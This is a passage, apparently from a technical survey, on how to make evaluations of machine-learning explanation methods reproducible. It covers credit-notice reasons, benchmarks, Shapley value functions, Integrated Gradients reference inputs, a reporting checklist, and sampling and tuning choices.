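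The two official examples can produce different notices. For example, an applicant might get 10 points for debt and 12 for payment history. The averages among applicants who barely passed are 14 and 18, so payment history is the larger shortfall (6 points versus 4). The averages among all applicants are 20 and 16, so debt is the larger shortfall (10 points versus 4). A lender that names only one reason could lawfully name either.

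Shanklin and colleagues apply their functional to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. The procedure groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the score difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among them. The notice names a fixed number of factors, those with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranks notices exactly as the following specification does:

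$$\text{Faith}(N) = \text{correlation over } D \text{ of } \big[\text{drop}(D),\ \text{share}(N, D)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of factors in the notice, and $D$ is a random group of factors, drawn with probabilities that come from Shapley values, that the program resets to the reference values. The drop is the resulting fall in the log-odds of default, and the share is the fraction of the notice's factors that $D$ contains. A notice scores well if the log-odds fall most when $D$ contains many of its factors.

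This specification uses the reference profile as the removal baseline, and here the three kinds of reason do help in choosing it. The applicant wants to know why the lender said no instead of yes, the first official example uses people near the pass mark, and a notice meant to educate should show where the application fell short of approval. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should lie near the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Their case is reasonable, but the law does not require such a reference, since the second official example compares the applicant with everyone.

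The reasons give less guidance when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Past delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a two-reason notice names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

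Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve does not work in general. In this example, it would select credit history and credit use, although correcting both achieves no more than correcting one. Where either of two faults is enough for a penalty, it would give no weight to either, because fixing one leaves the penalty in place. A third option is to choose the pair whose joint removal lowers the score most, as comprehensiveness would. That pair is delinquency and one of the two interacting factors, and removing both lowers the score by 7.

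The three specifications produce three different notices for the same applicant and model, and each names only factors that the model scored. The official interpretation does not specify which factors are principal when effects overlap. If the notices listed four reasons instead of two, all three specifications would name the same factors, so the protocol should also fix the number of reasons.

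## Which datasets and models should be fixed?

Two teams can use the same metric, including the same removal baseline, and still report different scores for the same explanation method because they explain different models or inputs. If one team retrains the loan model, the new version may rely more on late payments and less on debt. If the other team tests only applicants near the approval threshold, removing a feature will usually change the output more than it would for applicants the model rates as almost certain to repay.

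Researchers address this with benchmarks, which are published packages of data and scoring code, often with trained models, for testing explanation methods. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) provides tables of real data with two trained models for each, and a public leaderboard that ranks methods. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype web platform that scores methods on generated images with known answers. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered pictures of invented birds with removable parts. *MIB* (2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour.

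| Benchmark | Data | Models | What counts as correct | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | Seven real tables and one synthetic one | 16 trained models, two per dataset | The model's coefficients, or the rule behind the synthetic labels; otherwise the change in output when features change | Public |
| EXACT | Generated images, and brain scans with artificial lesions | Trained models to download | The pixels that determine the label | Withheld |
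| FunnyBirds | 50,500 images of 50 invented species | Three standard network designs and several specialised ones | The effect of removing a part, or the parts that suffice to identify the species | Public |
| MIB | Four language tasks, and a fifth in one track | Four language models, and a small network with a known structure | The effect of replacing values inside the model | One public set, one withheld |

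### From raw data to a scored explanation

A dataset's name does not fully specify a model's input. German Credit, a standard table of 1,000 loan applicants, has 20 features, but 60 after one-hot encoding, which replaces each categorical feature with several yes-or-no features. Removing the "top three features" can then mean removing three of the original features or three yes-or-no features that came from the same one. A protocol should specify the dataset version and include the processed file and the code that produced it.

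Teams need to split the data the same way into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a test set. MIB also fixes the altered input paired with each original input, since its scores depend on both.

Many explanation methods are slow, so teams often explain only part of the test data. Agarwal and colleagues use the first 1,000 test instances of each dataset. That rule is easy to repeat, but it gives a random sample only if the file is in random order. It also can't apply to German Credit, which has only 1,000 rows before the split, or to the Pima diabetes data, which has 768. A published list of row numbers would avoid both problems. Hesse and colleagues found that 500 test images gave stable results, though other data may need more.

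The trained weights should be public too, because running the same training script twice can produce different models. Clark and colleagues supply trained models for consistency, since earlier work found that a model's accuracy affects how well explanations score.

Some benchmarks also set a minimum accuracy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used MIB and included only pairs of model and task where the model answered at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly. A model that mostly guesses may have no mechanism for the task for an explanation method to find. A threshold makes more sense for comparing explanation methods than for auditing a model, because a lender, for example, has to explain the model it uses, however accurate it is.

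Whether to include wrongly classified inputs depends on the test. Hesse and colleagues exclude them from only one test, which checks whether an explanation names enough parts to identify the species. If the model got the species wrong, it may not have used those parts, so an accurate explanation could fail. *MIB* also drops wrongly answered inputs in one of its two tracks. This reason for excluding errors doesn't apply to metrics that only compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, and applicants whom the model wrongly denied may need explanations the most. A protocol could report scores for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

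### Correct about the model or about the data

Synthetic data seem to solve the main difficulty of evaluation, because whoever generated the labels knows which features matter. But a feature can matter to the model without having any relation to the label. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, let $z$ be random noise that is independent of it, and let the two features be

$$x_1 = y + z, \qquad x_2 = z.$$

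The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ always equals the label $y$. The feature $x_2$ contains no information about the label, but the model must subtract it to cancel the noise in $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution and we replace $x_2$ with its average of zero, the model's output has the wrong sign about 16 per cent of the time.

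The gradient of this model is $(1, -1)$, which gives both features equal weight. This describes the model correctly, but it is wrong about $x_2$ if read as showing which features are related to the label. One EXACT metric is the share of the total attribution that falls on features in the ground-truth explanation. If the ground truth contains only $x_1$, the gradient scores 0.5 (using absolute values). OpenXAI compares attributions for linear models with the model's coefficients. Here those are also 1 and −1, so the gradient would get a perfect score.

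Clark and colleagues defend the data standard because people use explanations to learn about the world. In their example, a model estimates the lighting from background pixels and uses it to correct the brightness of an object. Someone who sees those pixels highlighted may conclude that the background is related to the object's class. With medical images, a doctor could make the same mistake and look for disease in healthy tissue.

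Agarwal and colleagues defend the model standard. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, but the trained model uses C and D, which are correlated with them. An explanation that names C and D is then right, even though it would be marked wrong if compared with the rule behind the labels. This standard also has a practical advantage. If the sensor that records $x_2$ breaks, the model in the example starts making mistakes, and an explanation that left out $x_2$ would give the model's operators no warning.

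Only the model standard measures faithfulness, and only it fits the US rules on credit notices. The data standard suits other claims, such as the claim that a method helps scientists find biological signs of a disease. A protocol should state which standard it uses before anyone computes a score.

EXACT's main datasets show how the problem arises in practice. Each image contains one or two shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. In the simplest case, the model has to tell a T from an L. The additive version of an image is

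$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{background},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how visible the shape is. Smoothing the background makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside the shape can help the model cancel the noise inside it. The ground-truth explanation contains only the shape. In the studies on which EXACT builds, which tested up to 16 methods, popular methods often struggled to beat random attributions, and some did worse than simple edge detectors.

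These results don't clearly show that the explanation methods failed. Clark and colleagues would prefer models that rely only on the shapes, but they acknowledge that trained models use suppressors in practice. A low score can therefore come from a bad explanation or from an accurate explanation of a model that uses the background. A team could tell the two cases apart by replacing the background pixels that an explanation highlights and checking whether the output changes.

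Agarwal and colleagues instead designed their synthetic data so that both standards should give the same answer:

1. They generate points in well-separated clusters, with all features independent of one another within each cluster.
2. For each cluster, they randomly choose which features affect the label and how much weight each one has.
3. They compute the labels from those features and weights, and keep the list of features as the ground-truth explanation.

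They prove that an accurate model trained on such data will rely on the listed features. However, suppressors exist only when features are correlated, so making the features independent removes the case on which the two standards differ. A method that does well on these data may still mislead people about a table in which income, debt and rent are correlated.

Even when the correct answer comes from the model, it may favour one kind of explanation. On HELOC, a table of home-equity credit applications, plain gradients matched the coefficients of OpenXAI's logistic regression perfectly, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. Only about 20 per cent of SHAP's top features were on the correct list, compared with 15 per cent for random attributions. But SHAP also takes into account how far the applicant's values are from typical ones, so its low score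 is not evidence that its attributions were miscalculated.

A benchmark that takes its correct explanations from the data also needs models that have learned the rule behind the labels. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa) generated 4,082 synthetic tabular datasets and selected 11 that ranged from the worst to the best performance of a standard model. The correct explanation for each row is the set of features that produced its label. Where the model performed worst, it probably did not learn the rule, so a faithful explanation of the model should not match the one counted as correct. The proposed overall score still gives more weight to the harder datasets.

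Hesse and colleagues measure the model's behaviour directly, using rendered images of birds. Every bird has five parts (beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail), and each species has a unique combination of part designs. A program renders the same bird without one part and records how much the model's score for the species falls. It then computes the rank correlation between these drops and the importance the explanation assigns to each part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images stay within the training distribution.

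Across 24 combinations of model and explanation method, this correlation was a weak point for every method. The methods often found the important areas but did not rank them reliably. The measured drops are also an incomplete ground truth. Hesse and colleagues note that removing one part at a time treats the parts as if they acted separately, so it can miss a part that matters, as with overlapping reasons for a loan denial.

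### Benchmarks for language models

MIB applies a similar idea to the inside of a language model. A circuit is a set of components in a network, and connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. One task gives the model a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and the model should complete it with "Mary". The evaluation of a proposed circuit $C$ works as follows:

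1. The program keeps the circuit intact and replaces the values in the rest of the network with those produced by a different, fixed sentence.
2. It measures $m(C)$, how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to the answer for the other sentence.
3. It compares the result with the full network $N$ and with an empty circuit $\emptyset$:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

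4. It repeats this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network, and combines the values.

If $f$ is 1, the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full network does. One of MIB's two summary scores increases with $f$, and the other measures how far $f$ is from 1. A circuit with $f = 1.4$ does well on the first and badly on the second, so a protocol has to name the score as well as the benchmark.

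Arad and colleagues received eight methods for this track from three teams. On the task with names, using the small model GPT-2, a random choice of components had a distance of 0.75, the best earlier methods 0.03, and the best new ones 0.02. One of these new methods did worse than a simpler existing method on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

Methods in the other track locate where a model represents a specific variable, such as the continent of a city. One submission raised the average success rate for that variable in Llama 3.1 from 75 to 84 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods of this kind can learn a variable that is not in the model, in which case the score reflects the method more than the model.

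MIB includes a network from InterpBench, a collection of small networks trained to carry out known algorithms, so that methods can be checked against a known answer. Earlier benchmarks tested only whether a method could find the components, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on the same collection to test whether language models can describe what each component does.

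*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned competition in which each submission receives an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. The submission must predict, from the model's internals and behaviour, whether the model will still solve the changed versions. The organisers generate those versions from symbolic solutions and run the model on them to see whether it solves them. In a preliminary test on one model with 8 billion parameters, two simple baselines reached 58 and 69 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. This design avoids having to decide which internal components count as the correct explanation, but a submission could predict failures well without explaining them.

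### Equally accurate models

Suppose income and monthly rent are correlated among a lender's applicants. One model might rely on income and another on rent, and both could be equally accurate. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. The correct attributions for the two models would differ, so a benchmark with only one of them would not test whether an explanation method gives correct attributions for the other.

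Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models from six families on each of two tabular datasets, using four random seeds wherever training involved chance. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 models for California house prices, all boosted decision trees, and 27 for red wine quality ratings, all based on decision trees. They then shifted each feature by a fixed amount and computed the rank correlation between the size of the attributions and the resulting changes in the prediction.

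| Data | SHAP, mean | SHAP, range across models | LIME, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Wine quality | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.31 |

Random attributions score about zero. The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of method. Both methods lost more than 0.3 on the wine data, which Spieker and colleagues attribute to its eleven correlated features. The choice of model also mattered. On the wine data, LIME leads by only 0.02, while the SHAP scores differ by up to 0.15 between models of similar accuracy, so a team that tested a single model might well find SHAP ahead.

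Spieker and colleagues nevertheless found only a weak Rashomon effect. The most important feature differed between pairs of models in 10 to 12 per cent of cases with SHAP and in 3 per cent or fewer with LIME. When the SHAP explanations differed, the models' sensitivity usually did not differ as the explanations implied, so many of the differences may come from SHAP itself. LIME's agreement could also be misleading if its simple linear approximations hide real differences between models. Because the accuracy filter left only tree-based models, the result provides little evidence about how a tree and a neural network of equal accuracy would compare.

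Other results suggest that the type of model and the way it was trained matter more than the random seed. In FunnyBirds, the ranking of explanation methods changed between network designs. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training recipes and two base models, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of four techniques for finding the quirk from the model's internals varied widely with the recipe, and the ranking of recipes often changed with the quirk, the technique or the base model.

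They also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones. One technique identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time in the original models but only 16 per cent in the new ones, although both showed the behaviour equally strongly. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but they tested this with just one quirk, which was hard to detect anyway. Results from ten seeds of one recipe may therefore be precise for that recipe but generalise poorly to others.

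There is no established minimum number of models. For small models, three families with five seeds each, or 15 models per dataset, would be a reasonable default. OpenXAI's two models per dataset belong to different families, so a difference between them could come from the family, the training run or both. The SHAP range on the wine data implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 between models. Averaging over five models would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.02, enough to establish a lead of 0.10 but not one of 0.02. Explaining the same models with every method and comparing the scores model by model would help by removing the variation that the methods share.

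Most teams can't afford to train 15 large language models for an evaluation, but they can use several released models from different developers and vary the training recipe on small ones. If a claim is only about one deployed model, such as one a lender uses, the team should test that model and not claim that the winning explanation method is better in general.

### How benchmarks age

Freezing data and models lets later researchers reuse old results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ran its new method on MIB with three random seeds and took the scores of older methods from the original publication. It reports only the best-performing variant of the new method, a small example of how benchmarks become less reliable with repeated use. When researchers try many variants on the same test and publish only the best one, part of its lead is due to chance.

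The mathematics competition plans about 240 test cases, from 30 problems and at least eight models. If 20 teams guessed at random, the best would score about 56 per cent on average. MIB has only 50 withheld questions for its multiple-choice task, so each question changes a success rate by two percentage points.

Public datasets create a further problem when language models write the explanations, because the models may already know which features usually matter in a well-known table. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) compared six systems on public tables. A plain language model scored highest on faithfulness, at 0.74, while a random explanation would score 0.50. The study then removed the feature that general knowledge would rank highest and retrained the predictive model. The language model's score fell to 0.60, the lowest of the six. Much of its original score apparently came from good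 guesses about the data.

Fixed models also become outdated. MIB includes GPT-2, released in 2019, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. Some of its tasks also leave little room for improvement. On arithmetic with Llama 3.1, for example, an existing method already had a distance of 0.00, the best possible score. Štefánik and colleagues argue that such controlled settings limit how much benchmarks can help researchers understand the most capable models.

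Versioned releases allow a benchmark to change without making old scores meaningless. Each release gets a number that covers the data, the weights and the scoring code, and the old files remain available. *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2025), which introduces a new benchmark and reviews earlier ones, found that most of the earlier ones lacked versioning, although OpenXAI had it. Without a version number, readers can't tell whether a score changed because the method improved or because someone edited the evaluation code. The maintainers should also run a few older methods on both the old and the new release, so readers can see how much of a difference in scores comes from changes to the benchmark.

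Withheld test sets make it harder to tune a method to the answers. In EXACT, researchers upload their method's code, and the platform runs it on hidden images. MIB accepts finished circuits and scores them on hidden data. For the task with names, this data includes names that do not occur in the public sets. The mathematics competition will run submissions without internet access and limit how many each team can make. The limit matters because the organisers plan to show results on the hidden problems in real time, and each result gives a team some information about those problems.

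Keeping a test set hidden makes results harder to reproduce, since outsiders cannot recompute a score or find errors in the data, and the test disappears if its host shuts down. Publishing each hidden set when a new one replaces it would solve most of these problems. Until then, a paper can report scores on both the public and hidden sets, and a large gap between them would suggest that the method has been overfitted to the public one.

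Even a well-maintained benchmark can narrow what researchers study. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit research focuses on a few standard tasks largely because of the work needed to prepare suitable pairs of inputs for new ones. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well as on their artificial birds. For the loan model, a team could use synthetic applicants to check a method against known answers, a frozen public table to compare it with published results, and a sample of the lender's own applications to support any claim about its customers.

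## What must be fixed about the explanation methods?

Two teams can use the same metric, data and trained loan model, both report using SHAP, and still get different attributions for the same applicant. SHAP measures the model's output when only some features are known, but the model needs a value for every feature, and there are several ways to fill in the missing ones. Most explanation methods involve choices like this, which the method's name does not specify.

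### Absent features in Shapley values

The value function $v(S)$ is the number SHAP uses as the model's output when it knows only the features in the group $S$. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. This is the average change in $v$ when the feature joins, over every order in which the features could join. There are two common value functions:

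$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The interventional (or marginal) value function keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$, fills in the other features from randomly chosen applicants, and averages the model's output. The conditional (or observational) value function averages the output only over applicants who share the applicant's values for $S$. The two agree when the features are independent.

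Suppose a model's score is twice the applicant's income and does not depend on rent. Income and rent are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The applicant's income and rent are both −1.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | −2 | −2 |
| Rent | 0 | −1.6 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |
| **Attribution to income** | **−2** | **−1.2** |
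| **Attribution to rent** | **0** | **−0.8** |

The columns differ because a low rent suggests a low income. Given only the rent, the expected income is −0.8 and the expected score is −1.6. Adding income changes the expected score by −2 if it is added first but by only −0.4 if it is added after rent, for an average of −1.2.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives the conditional values for any linear model with two correlated features on this scale. If the model ignores rent and gives income the weight $\beta$, a correlation of $\rho$ produces a rent attribution of

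$$\phi_{\text{rent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\beta\,x_{\text{rent}}.$$

If the applicant's rent were +1 instead, its conditional attribution would be +0.8. The explanation would show a high rent as helping the applicant, although the model never uses rent.

Rozenfeld argues that conditional values should never be used when features are correlated. He shows that, with two features such as income and rent, they average two causal effects, that of income on rent and that of rent on income, neither of which is in the model. Interventional values are usually criticised for requiring the model to be run on impossible inputs, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. It can still distort an attribution badly if the model behaves erratically on such inputs.

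In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose, as does the choice between the model standard and the data standard for correct explanations. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because the interventional value $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly the amount by which resetting the feature lowers the log-odds.

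Their other experiment used gene data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 when the model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. An elastic net spreads weight across correlated features, so the model itself helped identify the relevant genes. A scientist may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

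Interventional values are better for claims about a particular model. In a US credit notice, for example, a conditional attribution could lead the lender to name rent as a reason even though the model does not score it. Conditional values also require more documentation. The conditional distribution is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so the team must estimate it and name the estimator in the protocol. The list of explained features also affects the results. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that did not use body mass index, adding that index to the list reduced the importance of the other features.

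Teams can't rely on a shared default for Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional one the most common. TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for models made of decision trees, offers an interventional version and a path-dependent one, which estimates conditional averages from the training rows that reached each branch. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases default to the interventional version. But one version of the SHAP documentation says its TreeExplainer switches to the path-dependent version if the user supplies no background data, and another lists the default only as "auto". The shapiq library also has a TreeExplainer, which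 defaults to the path-dependent version. Two papers that both report "TreeExplainer, default settings" may therefore have computed different quantities.

Researchers often justify Shapley values with a theorem showing that no other attributions satisfy certain axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects that different versions of Shapley values give very different results, which makes the uniqueness meaningless. The theorem applies only after researchers have chosen a value function, and it does not help them choose one.

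### Reference inputs in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$. It moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference $x'$ to the input $x$, and its attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Averaging helps when the model's output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the gradient is only 0.034 although the output has risen by 0.993 since $x = 0$. With a reference of 0, Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to the feature.

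The same survey uses $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) to show how the reference input affects attributions. If the reference is (0, 0), both features get 0.5. If it is (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different reference inputs.

A feature that equals its reference value gets zero attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. With a black reference image, black pixels get zero attribution even if the model recognises an object by its black stripes. A grey reference has the same problem with grey pixels. Averaging over many references drawn from the training data reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it needs more computation and adds sampling error. The reference input is separate from the removal baseline in a faithfulness metric, so a protocol should state both.

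The path also affects the attributions, although their total is the same on any path. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by changing $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives attributions of 0 and 1, whereas the straight line gives 0.5 and 0.5.

Programs approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, typically 20 to 300. With ten steps and the gradient taken at the start of each, the two attributions in the example are each 0.45 instead of 0.5, so they add up to 0.90 instead of 1. Teams should report this gap because it reveals approximation error, but a small gap does not guarantee that every attribution is accurate, since errors in different features can cancel.

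### The ten-item checklist

In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Items R1 to R3 specify the question, R4 to R7 the method, and R8 to R10 the evidence.

| Item | What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the single output under explanation | Readers compare attributions of a raw score with attributions of a probability |
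| R2 | What counts as a feature, how features are grouped, and how attributions are displayed | A change in encoding or colour scale looks like a change in the model's reasoning |
| R3 | The reference input or distribution | Readers don't know what the attribution compares the input with |
| R4 | The value function or the distribution of altered inputs | Features that the model ignores may get credit without explanation |
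| R5 | The path, or the way the program samples groups of features | Another team divides the same total differently |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies | Readers assume guarantees that the method lacks |
| R7 | The computing budget, seeds and uncertainty | Random variation passes for a finding |
| R8 | A check with randomised model weights or training labels | A picture that barely depends on the model passes for an explanation |
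| R9 | At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric | Readers judge the explanation by how plausible it looks |
| R10 | Known failure modes that apply | Readers trust the method where it is unreliable |

The output in R1 matters because many classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, then convert these logits into probabilities. If a feature raises the logits for both "repay" and "default" by 2, its attribution is +2 for the repayment logit but 0 for the repayment probability, which depends only on the difference between the two logits. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-odds times $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.50 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so applicants with confident predictions count far less in an average of probability gradients.

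Software also varies in which model output it explains. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer explains the model's raw output by default, which for many boosted-tree classifiers is the log-odds. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) presents software for models that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and its example converts logits to probabilities.

Grouping, part of R2, can change a ranking even when the attributions are computed the same way. Suppose one-hot encoding splits "housing" into three yes-or-no features with attributions of −0.05, −0.04 and −0.03, while debt gets −0.10. Debt ranks first if the three count separately, but housing ranks first if the team adds them up to −0.12. The Seldon documentation describes an option that combines such columns into one value per variable. Treating housing as a single feature from the start can give a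 value other than −0.12 if its columns interact with other features.

R2 also covers data preparation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that common steps such as binning a continuous feature can change SHAP importance substantially even when the classifier stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested this by binning age. The predicted class changed for only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of cases, but SHAP attributions changed materially for a large majority. Binning also changes the classifier's input, which can shift its output without changing the predicted class, so the explanation method isn't necessarily at fault.

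How attributions are displayed can hide or create differences between them. Suppose an attribution for a denied loan gives −0.03 to income and +0.04 to years in the job. Ranking by absolute value puts years in the job above income, even though it is not a reason for the denial. Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum makes a peak of 0.001 in one look as strong as a peak of 0.5 in another. Jang and Jo's software can group heart-signal attributions into bins of 25 samples, which is a tenth of a second at their sampling rate. If signed values are averaged within a bin, positive and negative attributions can cancel. Releasing the raw numbers with the picture lets others undo such choices.

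For R6, naming an axiom may not be enough. The Shapley dummy axiom gives zero credit to a feature that never changes the value function $v$. The conditional attributions in the income example satisfy this axiom and still give credit to rent, because learning the rent changes $v$ even though changing the rent does not change the model's output. A reader who sees that a method "satisfies the dummy axiom" may wrongly conclude that unused features get no credit.

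R8 responds to earlier experiments with guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images. Replacing a classifier's weights with random values left the method's heatmaps looking much the same, so they could not have shown much about what the model had learned. A method can pass this check and still give inaccurate explanations.

The checklist requires each team to disclose its choices but doesn't prescribe them. That is sensible for a single application, since a lender and a biologist may need different value functions. But two studies that use different reference inputs can't be compared directly, even if both are fully documented. A benchmark should therefore also require one common configuration, which teams can supplement with their own.

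The checklist is a proposal with two filled-in examples that leave gaps. One reports an infidelity of 0.012 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but not the number of noise samples used. Another team would need the full metric specification to reproduce the score.

### Seeds, budgets and fair tuning

Exact Shapley values for 20 features require the value function for more than a million groups. Many programs therefore sample $M$ random orders and average the feature's effect across them. If these effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average is

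$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.10$, the standard error is 0.010 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 400. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Suppose the true attributions of two features are −0.032 and −0.030. With 100 orders and independent errors, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, so the estimated ranking would be correct only slightly more than half the time. Making the gap of 0.002 twice its standard error would take about 20,000 orders. Reporting the two features as tied would often be more sensible.

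Fixing the random seed helps make a result repeatable, but does not make it more accurate. The same seed can still give different numbers if the program runs its steps in a different order or uses different hardware or software versions, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they re-implemented recourse methods. Their software resets the random state for each component, so execution order does not affect the results. A team should publish its seeds and software versions, and repeat the explanation with several seeds to measure how much the results vary.

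That spread also provides a noise floor, the amount the attributions vary when only the seed changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compares the effects of binning against such a floor for both SHAP and LIME. Without it, a method that varies a lot between seeds would appear especially sensitive to binning.

Comparing results across seeds does not reveal every error. Integrated Gradients with too few steps gives the same wrong answer every time, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to sampled groups of features, can be biased when the sample is small. Evaluators can check for these errors by rerunning some inputs with many more steps or samples. In one of the checklist's examples, Integrated Gradients with 200 steps is within 1 per cent of the result with 2,000. The protocol should set the acceptable error and the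 rule for increasing the number of steps or samples before anyone compares methods. Conditional Shapley values may need more samples when features are strongly correlated, since Chen and colleagues found that the estimates converge more slowly in that case.

Background data are another source of sampling error. The checklist's other example reports TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows as having no sampling error. That is true for those rows, but another 1,000 rows from the same training data would give somewhat different attributions. Publishing the rows lets others reproduce the attributions, and repeating the calculation with other rows shows how much the attributions depend on the choice of rows.

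Competing methods also need comparable tuning. Ahmed and colleagues used the settings from each original paper or its official code, because a full search over 27 methods would have taken too much computation. This policy is easy to repeat and prevents a team from tuning only its own method, but it favours methods whose original data and models resemble the new ones.

The alternative is to give every method the same tuning budget on validation data, choose its settings by a metric named in advance, and score it once on the test data. The budget could be a number of trials or an amount of computing time. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, one method took 265 seconds to produce its counterfactuals and another took half a second. With equal time, the faster method could try hundreds of settings for each one the slower method tried. An equal number of trials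 is fairer for comparing the quality of explanations, while equal time makes sense if computing time will limit the real application. Reporting scores under both the published and the tuned settings would show how much of a method's lead comes from tuning.

Tuning can also exploit the metric, for instance by matching the reference input of Integrated Gradients to the metric's removal baseline. The protocol should therefore fix choices that determine what an explanation measures, such as the reference input and value function, and allow tuning only of settings such as the number of steps.

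### When two methods disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues named the tendency of explanation methods to contradict one another the disagreement problem. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The survey argues that many such comparisons involve methods that compute different quantities, and it proposes four steps for investigating a disagreement:

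1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and reference inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no mismatch.

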